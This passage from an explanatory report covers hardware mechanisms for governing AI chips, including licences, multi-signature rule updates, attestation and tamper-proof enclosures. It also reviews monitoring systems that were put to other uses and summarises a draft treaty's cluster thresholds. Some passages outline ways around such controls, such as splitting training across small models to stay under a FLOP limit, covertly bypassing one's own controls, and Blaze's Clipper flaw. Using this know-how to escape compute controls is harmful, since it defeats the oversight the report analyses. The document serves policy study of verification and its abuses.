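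The newspaper would depend instead on whoever writes the rules. If chips only report, a government that objects to a computation has to find out about it and then act against the owner, perhaps in court. Chips that enforce rules let the rule-makers prevent the computation on every machine at once, without bringing a case against anyone. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the rule-makers could "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the devices.

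By contrast, they argue that chips that only verify would give states no coercive power they lack today, since a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. That is true in that the chip itself stops nobody, but a certificate that owners can't forge also makes their refusal to provide one more revealing. A government could order every data centre to prove that it had not run a certain program and treat failure to do so as an admission, whereas today it would have to send investigators.

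Petrie and colleagues also concluded that a chip that reports nothing is probably not feasible, at least at first. A chip can't detect its user's intentions. A model searching software for weaknesses does the same arithmetic whether the user means to repair them or exploit them, so officials would still want information from elsewhere. Rival states also wouldn't trust the first enclosures to withstand every attack, so they would send inspectors to look for damage, and the inspectors would need a list of who owns the chips and where they are. Early chips that enforce rules would therefore probably come with a register of owners.

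A small design choice could add still more reporting. Before chips can exchange encrypted data, each guarantee processor needs the others' public keys. According to Petrie and Aarne, the processor can either look them up in a table stored on the device or ask an outside "governance system" for permission to connect. With the second method, an authority learns which chips are about to work together before they start, and can refuse the connection.

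Petrie and colleagues also describe a compromise that needs no outside rule-maker. An owner could bind its own chips to a rule for a fixed period, with no way to back out early, and let others confirm the commitment. Two rival companies or states could each commit on condition that the other did. This would not restrain anyone who declined to take part, so it suits an agreement between a few large developers better than a worldwide ban.

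### Chips that need a licence to start

A remote off-switch is hard to build because the owner controls every cable into the building and can block a signal that tells a chip to stop. Petrie and colleagues say the only reliable method is to make the chip stop unless it keeps receiving permission. An authority signs a licence valid for, say, three months. The guarantee processor checks the signature, tracks the time and shuts the chip down when the licence runs out. The licence is a short file, so someone could carry it by hand into a data centre with no internet connection.

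In May 2025 Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former particle physicist, proposed something similar for exported chips. He told Reuters he was planning a bill that would direct American regulators to write rules for tracking the chips and for preventing them from booting up without a proper licence under the export controls. He said the technology for tracking was readily available and largely built into Nvidia's chips already. Independent experts agreed with him about tracking, but their endorsement did not extend to the technology for preventing chips from booting up.

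Later that month Foster became a sponsor of the Chip Security Act in the House, according to Mulligan's *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) described the bill as a requirement to verify where chips are. Huizenga's 2026 version neither requires nor forbids a kill switch.

Requiring a licence to start would not let the authority see what a chip computes, but it would let the authority treat owners differently. An official could renew one company's licence and let another's lapse, whereas a rule against runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP applies to everyone. Under Foster's plan, the American government would have issued the licences and so gained this power over data centres in other countries.

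*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the study's third volume, suggests that chips accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that a company would lose its chips only if all of them refused. This would protect a company that had offended one government, but it would equally protect one that was breaking the agreement with its own government's help. States that wanted strict enforcement would probably press for licences that need several signatures, which would make it easier to cut a company off.

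### Who signs the updates

Rules for AI chips would go out of date quickly, and the first versions would have bugs. FlexHEG devices therefore accept new firmware (the basic software built into a device), which can include new rules. The guarantee processor holds a list of authorised signers' public keys. When an update arrives, the processor checks each signature against the list, counts each signer once, and installs the update if the count reaches a required number. An update can also change the list or the required number, so anyone who gets one update approved can choose who approves the next.

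If one government holds the only key, it can impose any rule that the guarantee processor can check. It could slow down every chip in a rival country, or block models that compete with those of its own companies. Petrie and Aarne propose dividing this power by requiring *k* signatures out of *n*. If five blocs of states each held one key, for example, a rule would need signatures from *k* of the five.

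| Signatures required | Who can impose a rule | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| One government's | That government | Nobody else |
| Four of five | Any four blocs | Any two blocs |
| All five | All the blocs together | Any single bloc |

If a rule needs four of five signatures, no bloc can act alone, but four can still act against the fifth. Aarne and Petrie give the example of four blocs slowing down a type of chip used mainly in one country, either because of a political quarrel or to make a leading country share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to foresee this and insist on a veto, which in practice means requiring all five signatures. The bloc least worried about AI would then decide how strict the rules could be.

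Aarne and Petrie see the need for consensus as a protection against abuse, because rival states would only agree on a rule that dealt with a real danger to international security. Requiring consensus protects states from one another but does much less for their citizens, because governments that agree on little else may still want to suppress some of the same uses of computers. For example, five governments could all welcome a rule against models that help people get around censorship, and customers would have no key to refuse it with.

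A deadlock could be very damaging. Each version of the rules has to expire, for example after three months, because owners could otherwise keep the old rules by never updating. If the signers can't agree on a new version in time, all the chips lock. If every data-centre AI chip had the mechanism, hospitals and weather services would lose the use of their chips, as would AI laboratories. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a signer secretly finds a way around the controls on its own chips, then refuses to sign, which disables everyone else's. One bloc could do this alone if all five had to sign, but it would need an accomplice if four signatures were enough.

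To prevent such a shutdown, a smaller group could be allowed to extend the existing rules. If three of five signatures are enough for an extension, it takes three blocs to halt the system. But three blocs could then approve a stricter update in public and privately extend the old version for their own data centres. Their chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Chips could attest to the version they are running, but a bloc could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each bloc's signing key inside a tamper-proof device that will not sign two conflicting versions, but they leave this idea for further research.

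### How a narrow rule could become a broad one

Petrie and colleagues value flexibility because nobody yet knows which AI dangers will turn out to be real. With updatable rules, states could respond to a new danger without negotiating another treaty or replacing their chips. They could also use updates to turn a limit on training runs into something much more intrusive. The guarantee processor needs only operation counts to enforce a FLOP limit, but it is a general-purpose computer with access to the data itself, so changing the rule only requires changing its program.

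One possible addition, which Aarne and Petrie suggest in their study, is to have the guarantee processor detect and block especially risky kinds of biological data with fairly simple detectors. Such detectors can also search for other patterns, such as passages from a banned book. They also consider running a language model on the device to review its activity logs, and point out that an updated checker could find violations in old logs that an earlier one had missed. The logs describe operations, not the text of conversations, but someone could still apply a new rule to work done months before anyone proposed the rule.

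Evasion would create pressure for such additions. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an earlier memo on the proposal, argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they are sure that no credible effort would get around them. A developer might stay under a FLOP limit by training several smaller models, each good at one kind of question, and sending each user's message to the right one, because from inside a chip each model would look like a separate, lawful project.

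Petrie and colleagues offer two remedies for this. Developers could tell a regulator what each model is for, or chips could require an authenticated connection between an individual human user and the model, so that a developer could not secretly route messages from one model to another. The second remedy would require ordinary users to prove something about themselves to enforce a training limit that has nothing to do with them.

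Once the signers approved a change like this, it could reach every chip within one update period without anyone visiting a data centre. Owners could read the new rules if the code was public. Their customers might notice only that some jobs no longer ran.

Updates could not extend the system to machines without a guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie say that enforcement belongs only on specialised AI chips, never on people's own communication devices. They say states could probably exempt gaming processors too, because large companies would find it hard to gather enough of them unnoticed and nobody could recall those already sold. They acknowledge that governments might be tempted to put controls on the most powerful consumer chips if small amounts of computing proved dangerous, but they advise against it because determined criminals would use older chips instead.

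### The two uses of confidential computing

Much of flexHEG builds on confidential computing, which cloud companies already sell as a privacy feature. A hospital might use it to keep the cloud company's staff from reading patients' records. Before sending the records, the hospital has to know that the protection is real and that nobody has swapped in software that leaks them. So the machine first sends a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the machine and the software it has loaded. The hospital sends the records only if the statement is correct.

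A foreign government's inspector can use the same statement as the hospital to confirm that the machine is running a particular program. Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were developing records of AI training based on such statements. In EQTY Lab's method, keys in the processors sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key signs the code and data that the developer adds later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures.

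Such a record hides the work from the cloud company but not from the auditor. Hiding it from both requires a trusted program that checks the logs inside the protected hardware and releases only a verdict. A developer could also avoid the procedure by running other software, because ordinary confidential computing can prove what a machine did but can't make it follow a rule.

The protection can also hinder inspection. In one design, the guarantee processor reads the AI chip's memory directly. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's confidential computing blocks other companies' devices from doing this and might have to be modified to allow it. Blocking such access is what the hospital paid for. A modified version would still keep out the cloud company's staff, but a processor whose rules other people could update would be able to read the patients' records. The hospital would then have to trust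 whoever holds the update keys about as much as it once had to trust the cloud company.

### How much of the system exists

When the three volumes appeared in April 2025, the complete system was still a proposal. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that uses detailed measurements of a chip's power use. Others had used confidential computing to test an AI model without the testers seeing the model or the developer seeing the questions. Nvidia's own confidential computing for AI was an early version that worked only within a single server, while a large training run needs thousands. Dalrymple had divided the question of feasibility into six smaller problems, and not all of them had solutions.

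Attestation has since come into wider commercial use through Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, but that service has no sealed enclosure and cannot block a computation.

The enclosure may be the hardest part to get right. Petrie and Aarne found four products for protecting cryptographic keys that had the top rating under the American standard for such devices, but they think a state could probably break even the best enclosures available. An AI chip is harder to seal than these products because it gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and any opening for air or coolant could also let an attacker in.

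They estimated that an outside research effort would cost between $10 million and $100 million. If the mechanism's parts fitted easily onto existing machines, perhaps by replacing the card that connects each server to the network, deployment could take two to four years. Building the mechanism into new AI chips would be more secure but slower. They estimated that this would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work, including design and the gradual replacement of older chips. A company that started at the end of 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2034. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call for a publicly backed, open research programme to speed this up, and promise verification without "intrusive surveillance".

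### The proposed safeguards and their weaknesses

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse". They add that states are unlikely to build one unless they come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons, and that such states would impose some form of oversight anyway. A chip that releases only a certificate would be better for privacy than inspectors reading a company's files. But governments that frightened of AI would also be the least likely to keep the chip's rules narrow.

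Aarne and Petrie want participating states to limit the system to real threats to international security and to write protections against abuse into their laws or even their constitutions. They also propose technical safeguards.

One option is to publish the hardware designs and code so that anyone can look for backdoors. This would partly answer Nvidia's objection to hidden controls, but experts can miss a subtle flaw in a public design. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards. They suggest that rival states design the parts together and justify each choice to one another. Alternatively, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results.

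Inspectors would also have to confirm that factories follow the published design. Aarne and Petrie propose taking one device in every thousand for thorough testing. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.63.

With only ten altered devices, it falls to about 1 percent, and a single compromised device could be enough to steal a powerful model. Cameras in the factories and random allocation of chips to buyers would make such an attack harder. However, neither open designs nor sampling would protect anyone from an abusive rule with the right signatures, because a chip that enforced it would match the published design.

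Limits fixed in hardware are meant to address that danger. Each device could have a permanent baseline, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. Small clusters could always run any program, and larger ones could always run programs that the authorities had once approved as safe, whatever the signers decided. Later rule-makers could not restrict what a university with a few servers runs, and a deadlock would no longer shut everything down.

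Later updates can neither remove such a right nor repair it because, as *Flexible Hardware-based Security-aware Mechanisms and Architectures* points out, nobody can patch hardware after manufacture. If someone found a way to make a huge cluster look like many small ones, the loophole would last as long as the chips did. The size of the baseline is also hard to choose. Petrie and Aarne warn that a generous baseline would leave little to govern, while a very strict one would be almost the same as having none.

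A more ambitious limit would prevent future rules from adding a kill switch or making chips report to an authority. Engineers would first have to define "reporting" so precisely that a simple, unchangeable program could recognise it in any future update. Petrie and colleagues think early versions of the technology most likely could not do this. Even if later versions could, they see little guarantee that the people who set the rules would choose to restrict themselves.

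## Earlier monitoring systems that were put to other uses

The designers of a monitoring system can promise to keep it narrow, but they can't bind the officials who later run it. Five older systems relevant to AI agreements offer some evidence about when such promises hold: an encryption chip with built-in police access, the UN's monitoring equipment in Iraq, a network for bank payments, the wiretap systems in American phone companies, and a worldwide set of sensors for detecting nuclear tests. Opponents of chip tracking usually cite the encryption chip, although it is a poor example of a system that changed its purpose.

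### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the American phone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls well enough to make wiretaps useless. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the US government worried that criminals would buy the device, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative and officials persuaded AT&T to use it. In return, the government agreed to buy a large number of the new phones, at more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model.

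The alternative was the Clipper chip, which the government announced in April 1993. It encrypted calls strongly but allowed the police to decrypt them through a system called key escrow. Every chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held a share of it. Agents would have had to take four steps to listen to a call.

1. They recorded the encrypted call, along with a 128-bit block of data that the chip sent first.
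2. They decrypted the block with a key common to all Clipper chips. Inside were the chip's serial number (32 bits), the key for that one call (80 bits) and a checksum for detecting errors (16 bits). The call's key was still locked with the chip's permanent key.
3. They gave the serial number to both agencies, and each returned its share of the permanent key.
4. They combined the shares, unlocked the call's key and decrypted the call.

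Splitting the key between two agencies prevented a corrupt employee at one of them from listening to anyone. It gave little protection against the government, because both agencies were part of it. Each chip's key was also permanent, so agents who obtained it for one call could have decrypted any other call they had recorded from that chip. The proposals for AI chips that accept new rules would divide the update keys among rival states, which is a much better safeguard against any single government.

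Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994. The chip would not decrypt a call until it received a valid block from the other phone, but it could not confirm the other chip's serial number or permanent key, so it relied on the block's 16-bit checksum. Such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user who kept trying random blocks would find an acceptable fake after about that many attempts. In his draft, Blaze put the time at 28 minutes, or about 39 attempts a second. The user could then make a fully encrypted call, and police who recorded it would recover nothing.

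NIST, the government's standards agency, was unworried. Its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* said that nobody would wait 28 minutes to start a phone call, and that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would use a different product. The first point was weaker for email, one of the uses of the card Blaze had tested. The second point was a serious admission, because it meant the system would mostly catch people who weren't trying to avoid wiretaps.

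Industry now uses the Clipper story against chip tracking, sometimes inaccurately. The flaw Blaze found let users shut the police out, and his draft said it did not help an attacker read anyone's messages. Yet the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in an article against the Chip Security Act, claims that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access" through the backdoor. Nvidia's *No Backdoors, No Kill Switches, No Spyware* refers more vaguely to flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. Clipper did create a danger of unauthorised access, but through the agencies' growing database of keys, which Blaze considers one of the plan's fundamental problems.

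Clipper had failed by 1996. AT&T's phone was the only full product that used it, and the Justice Department was the phone's only significant buyer. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw, because it required special hardware at a time when software could encrypt messages for almost nothing. The government proposed other versions of key escrow for a few years, then gave up and relaxed its export rules on encryption. Police seem to have managed without key escrow. Blaze cites an official count of 3,194 legal wiretaps in one year, in which investigators encountered encryption six times and still got the evidence every time.

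Clipper's designers openly intended it for wiretapping, and hardly anyone used it long enough for officials to find another purpose, so it was not a case of function creep. AT&T's product, which began as a way to prevent wiretaps, did change its purpose.

Clipper is also a weak comparison for location checks, because the key that a chip uses to answer a ping can't unlock anyone's data. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank that supports such checks, contrasts Clipper with hardware designs that protect users' privacy. Clipper is a better warning about chips with updatable rules, since a processor inside them could read users' data.

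Clipper's history is too reassuring in one respect, though. Clipper failed because customers bought other products, but a company that objects to monitoring on its AI chips has far fewer alternatives, so a bad design could stay on the market for years.

### UN weapons inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry out most of the checks. UNSCOM depended on governments to lend it experts and equipment, and the United States lent a great deal of both.

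American intelligence agencies listened to Iraqi communications through UNSCOM in two ways, one with its leaders' knowledge and one without. The operation they knew about began as part of UNSCOM's own work, because inspectors wanted to hear the orders given to Iraqi security forces who were hiding weapons from them. In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried commercial scanners that picked up the forces' coded radio messages. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States then interpreted the recordings, according to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999).

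The same forces protected Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were also useful to a government that wanted him removed. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts about weapons and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that this material helped American forces choose targets when they bombed Iraq in December 1998. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials called the intelligence a by-product of the inspections and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam.

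Participants disagreed about who controlled the operation. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, said the UN's inspectors did. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, agreed about the early period but said the United States took over in April 1998 with the approval of Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler. According to a press report republished by Global Policy Forum, Ritter said that by July the system was largely automatic and Americans could listen remotely. He also made claims that are harder to assess, including a suggestion that nine CIA officers on an inspection team might have organised a coup attempt in June 1996. CBS News noted that he did not offer proof of everything he alleged.

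The operation that UNSCOM's leaders did not know about used the cameras in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system, as Gellman (1999) described in the *Washington Post* that March. The system eventually covered more than 300 weapons sites and research facilities. For the first three years the cameras recorded onto tapes, which inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations, so inspectors could see distant sites almost as events happened.

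Gellman reported that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they hid extra antennas inside. The Iraqi army sent its orders between hilltop towers in narrow microwave beams, which aircraft and satellites could rarely intercept but a relay station near the right tower could. The antennas collected ordinary military messages between commanders and their troops, which had little to do with forbidden weapons. One UNSCOM inspector told Gellman that the commission had no interest in an Iraqi army corps' "troop rotation policy".

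The United States already received the scanner recordings, but its agencies wanted a source of their own because, one official said, they "did not want to rely on a multinational body" that might change how it worked. They recognised that discovery could discredit international arms control and judged the risk worth taking. They did not tell Ekeus or Butler. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA informed Butler's American deputy, Charles Duelfer, so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not interfere.

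Several people nearly discovered the eavesdropping. UNSCOM's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer who had designed the relays, and Washington recalled the colonel. Some of UNSCOM's technical staff noticed bursts of radio signals from the ground whenever American U-2 spy planes flew over, but they could not trace them. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and reported a suspected American listening operation. British intelligence intercepted his message and asked the NSA for an explanation in May 1997, but did not get one. None of this became public until American officials talked to a reporter.

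Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have spotted anything strange. But the government's spokesmen stopped repeating their categorical denials once Gellman presented them with the details. The account is probably right in outline, though nobody has proved it in public.

#### What the disclosures did to inspections

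Disclosure of the spying made it much harder to restart UNSCOM's work in Iraq, though the spying had not directly ended the inspections. Iraq had banned weapons inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the UN withdrew its staff just before the December bombing. The press first reported the scanner operation on 6 January 1999. The reports supported Iraq's long-standing claim that the inspectors were spies, which Washington had called propaganda, and strengthened Russia's case for abolishing the commission.

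In March 1999 a UN panel proposed remedies, which Springer describes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The panel advised UNSCOM to use UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible, and to use monitoring only to carry out Security Council resolutions. It also wanted monitoring to be "if anything, more intrusive" than before. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body in December 1999, but Iraq kept inspectors out until late 2002. Meanwhile, the CIA conceded in a report quoted in Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) that Iraq's weapons programmes were difficult to judge without anyone on the ground.

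Of the five precedents, UNSCOM is the closest to an international inspectorate for AI. Such a body would probably also borrow engineers and equipment from the few countries that have them, and it would install devices that send data out of sensitive buildings. An intelligence agency would see the same opportunity as in 1996, perhaps a better one, because a recording device in a data centre would sit on the cable that carries the traffic.

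The fingerprinting scheme for data centres partly guards against this by giving the operator a copy of everything the inspector's device sends down the fibre, which would reveal any extra data. But the antennas in Iraq apparently used a separate radio link, which would not appear in a copy of the fibre traffic. The operator would also have to block radio signals and search the device for transmitters, though a search could miss them. If Gellman is right, Iraqi technicians handled the relays and still didn't find the antennas.

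Countries inspected under an AI agreement would be in a stronger position than Iraq, which had lost a war and could not inspect anyone in return. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, argued that Iraq was no precedent because other arms-control arrangements are voluntary. That is a fair point about bargaining power, since China could insist on building half of the equipment and walk out if it found an antenna. But a voluntary agreement also collapses more easily, so one discovery of spying could do more damage than it did in Iraq.

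### Payment records after September 2001

Banks send one another payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks. A typical message names the payer, the recipient, their accounts and the amount. By 2015 SWIFT connected more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories and carried more than 32 million messages a day. Its purpose was to move money reliably, so it kept copies of recent messages in case something went wrong.

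One of the copies was in a data centre in Virginia. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began to demand records from it with administrative subpoenas, which do not need a judge's approval. The CIA was also involved. SWIFT handed over large batches of messages, and American analysts searched them for people with suspected links to terrorism. SWIFT obtained some restrictions, including outside auditors and a rule that each search had to be tied to a suspected terrorism link. Bank customers did not know about the programme until three American newspapers disclosed it on 23 June 2006.

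American officials said the records had helped them catch terrorists, which may well be true. European regulators objected that SWIFT had broken data-protection law by secretly supplying Europeans' records to a foreign government. SWIFT then reorganised its storage so that messages within Europe stayed in Europe, and from 2010 the Treasury could no longer get them with an American subpoena. So the United States had to negotiate access with the European Union. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and accepted a revised one in July.

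Under the revised agreement, the EU's police agency, Europol, must approve each American request, and officials may use the data only against terrorism. Oversight was poor at first. In 2011, Europol's data-protection supervisors found that the written requests were too vague to judge whether they were necessary, and that Europol had approved them all. In 2013, documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden led to reports that the NSA was also getting SWIFT data outside the agreement. The European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the European Commission said it had found no evidence of a breach and kept the agreement in place.

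The resemblance to compute verification is strongest for cloud companies' customer records and the operating data in Nvidia's cloud. To obtain any of this, an agency would need a legal demand, a company within reach of its courts, and a secrecy order, but no new sensors. For SWIFT, the location of a backup copy determined whose law applied, though nobody had chosen that location with spying in mind. An AI agreement could settle in advance where the records are stored and which courts can demand them.

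The SWIFT case also suggests that an extension can be revised later. Once the public knew about the access, Europeans had enough leverage to replace the secret arrangement with a written agreement that limited what the data could be used for, though they did not end the access. The agreement came nine years after the first subpoenas, and for nearly five of those years the people in the records could not object because the program was secret.

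### Wiretap systems that Chinese hackers reached

In 1994, while Clipper was failing, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. It required phone companies and their equipment makers to design their networks so that police with a court order could intercept calls. Congress was open about the purpose, and both houses passed the bill by voice vote. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission read the law broadly to extend the duty to broadband providers and some internet phone services, much as BIS later read export law to cover remote access.

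The most damaging new use was by Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to China's Ministry of State Security. China denies involvement. The group broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and obtained records of calls and messages from more than a million users. Some of its targets worked on the 2024 presidential campaigns. The hackers also reached the systems that the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps, and reportedly got a nearly complete list of the phone numbers that the Justice Department was monitoring. American newspapers revealed the intrusions in the second half of 2024.

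Such a list is extremely valuable to a spy agency, which can check it for its own agents' numbers to learn which of them the FBI has found and which can carry on. For a time, a foreign government may have been able to get this information from a system the police had built to watch suspects.

The hackers generally exploited weaknesses in routers and other network equipment, and public accounts do not establish that they got in through the wiretap systems. They would probably have stolen many call records even if Congress had never passed the law. The law matters more for what they found once inside, because the companies had to maintain a means of interception and keep track of its targets.

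An AI inspectorate would hold similar information. Its files would show how many chips everyone had, which data centres it suspected and which it had stopped checking. A state planning a secret training run would want those files more than almost any others. Splitting the records among several holders and deleting old ones would limit what one break-in could reveal. Neither measure would protect the current list of suspected data centres, which inspectors need to do their work.

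The phone companies are a less exact comparison for location checks, because a stolen register of chips would contain no conversations, though it would help smugglers and might help military planners. The comparison is much closer for the archives of chatbot traffic that some verification designs require, because a thief could get both the messages and the list of items under inspection.

### Sensors that listen for nuclear tests

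The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear test explosions. It has 188 signatories but is not in force, because nine countries that must ratify it first, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so. A preparatory commission in Vienna has built the monitoring system anyway, with 321 stations and 16 laboratories planned around the world. Seismometers detect vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones and low-frequency sound detectors monitor the oceans and the air, and filters catch radioactive particles.

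The network also detects earthquakes. In December 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed more than 200,000 people around the Indian Ocean, many of whom received no warning. The commission's member states agreed to a trial in which the network supplied data to tsunami warning centres, and in 2006 they approved a permanent arrangement. The centres now receive the readings within moments. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the commission also shared radiation measurements with other international organisations.

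This is also function creep, but governments agreed to the new use through the body that runs the network and announced it, and people on threatened coasts had good reason to welcome it.

The test-ban network resembles an AI inspectorate more in its organisation than in its data, since it is permanent and international. Countries generally operate the stations on their own territory, and the centre in Vienna collects the readings and shares them with all members. A government can't secretly keep the interesting readings to itself, as the United States did with the recordings from Iraq, because the other members have them too.

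The data are also mostly about rocks, water and air, and contain no names or payments. But they can be militarily sensitive. In November 2017 two of the underwater stations recorded the loss of the Argentine submarine *San Juan*, and the commission passed the information to Argentina to help the search. Navies try hard to hide their submarines, and a more sensitive network might reveal more about them than its members would like.

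AI monitoring could also have welcome side uses. For instance, parties might agree to share data centres' power readings with electricity grid operators. This would be harder to justify than tsunami warnings, because power readings also contain information about the data centres' customers. The member states might all vote for it without consulting those customers.

### How far the precedents go

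| System | Information within reach | Who ran the equipment | Who chose the new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | Calls, for whoever held both shares of a key | Phone owners, with keys at two US agencies | Nobody |
| UNSCOM's relays | Iraqi military orders | American technicians on loan to the UN | US intelligence, without telling UNSCOM's chairmen |
| SWIFT | Names, accounts and payments | A cooperative of banks | US Treasury, by subpoena |
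| Wiretap systems | Calls and a list of targets | Phone companies | Foreign hackers |
| Test-ban network | Vibrations, sound and radioactive particles | Host countries and a centre in Vienna | Member states, by agreement |

These cases show that founders' intentions are not enough to keep a verification system to its original purpose, though they don't show that every such system becomes a tool of surveillance. In Iraq, at SWIFT and in the phone companies, someone could get readable information that went well beyond the original task. Designs that release only a yes or no, as information barriers are meant to do in warhead inspections, would remove much of the temptation to use a system for other purposes, provided that nobody else can get at the data behind the answer.

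Control of the equipment mattered most in Iraq, where the technicians who maintained the relays could add whatever they liked. Monitoring systems can also be misused when their operators are honest. SWIFT built no secret access, but it received an order it felt obliged to obey, and the phone companies failed to keep hackers out. An AI agreement would therefore have to restrict what companies can be made to hand over and limit what they store in the first place.

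These cases don't show how likely an AI monitoring system is to be misused, because four of the five are well known because something went wrong. Suppose the world had 100 monitoring systems and officials misused ten of them. If journalists wrote about eight of those ten and two of the other 90, a reader would find ten cases, eight of them misuse, and conclude that 80 percent of systems are misused, when the true figure was 10 percent.

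Secrecy creates an error in the other direction, because some monitoring systems with no known history of other uses may have been put to them in secret. The antennas in Iraq became known because officials talked, and SWIFT's customers learned about the subpoenas from newspapers nearly five years late. A fair estimate of how often this happens would require listing systems without regard to their later reputation and investigating each one with access to classified files. No government is likely to allow that soon.

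## A draft treaty that would monitor small clusters

Most of the schemes described so far apply to machines that only large organisations own. The American remote-access rule takes effect at about 758 H100s, and RAND's verification proposals concern thousands of chips running for months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets its threshold at 16 H100s.

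Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the draft treaty. MIRI is an American research organisation that wants states to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the draft, which has fifteen articles and a commentary, the United States and China would lead a halt that might last decades. The authors think superintelligence would plausibly lead to human extinction, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the halt. They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

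### Which machines count

The draft covers any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they share work over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The draft applies regardless of what the owner uses the machines for. Its examples include "every supercomputer", so weather services would have to declare theirs.

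The draft treaty is meant to exclude households. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so matching 16 of them would take 48 to 160 home computers. Very few people own that many, but a gaming café or an animation studio might. The draft counts graphics processors as AI chips, along with other hardware that can be effectively repurposed for AI, and it adds up all the machines at one site. The memory test makes the threshold even easier to reach. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which 54 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each would exceed. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, which could exempt such businesses.

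An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It had no memory test, and it gave control to an agency with a 15-member council that decided most questions by majority. The November 2025 draft gives control to the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues kept the cluster size and the main training limits in the July 2026 conference version.

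### What a small laboratory would have to show

| Computing used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

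The draft treaty would ban AI training runs starting at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold in the revoked American executive order. Under these rules, GPT-3 would have needed approval, and Google's PaLM would have been illegal.

The cluster limit is meant to keep undeclared machines from approaching the banned amount of computation. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

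Suppose a university laboratory owns 24 H100s and wants to train a model on hospital scans. It could keep its chips but would have to move them to a monitored facility and use them remotely. At the same speed, its run would pass 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about five days, so before starting, the laboratory would have to submit its code, all its training data and an estimate of the computing involved to the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the agreement from day to day. An American and a Chinese inspector at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the model or order a pause.

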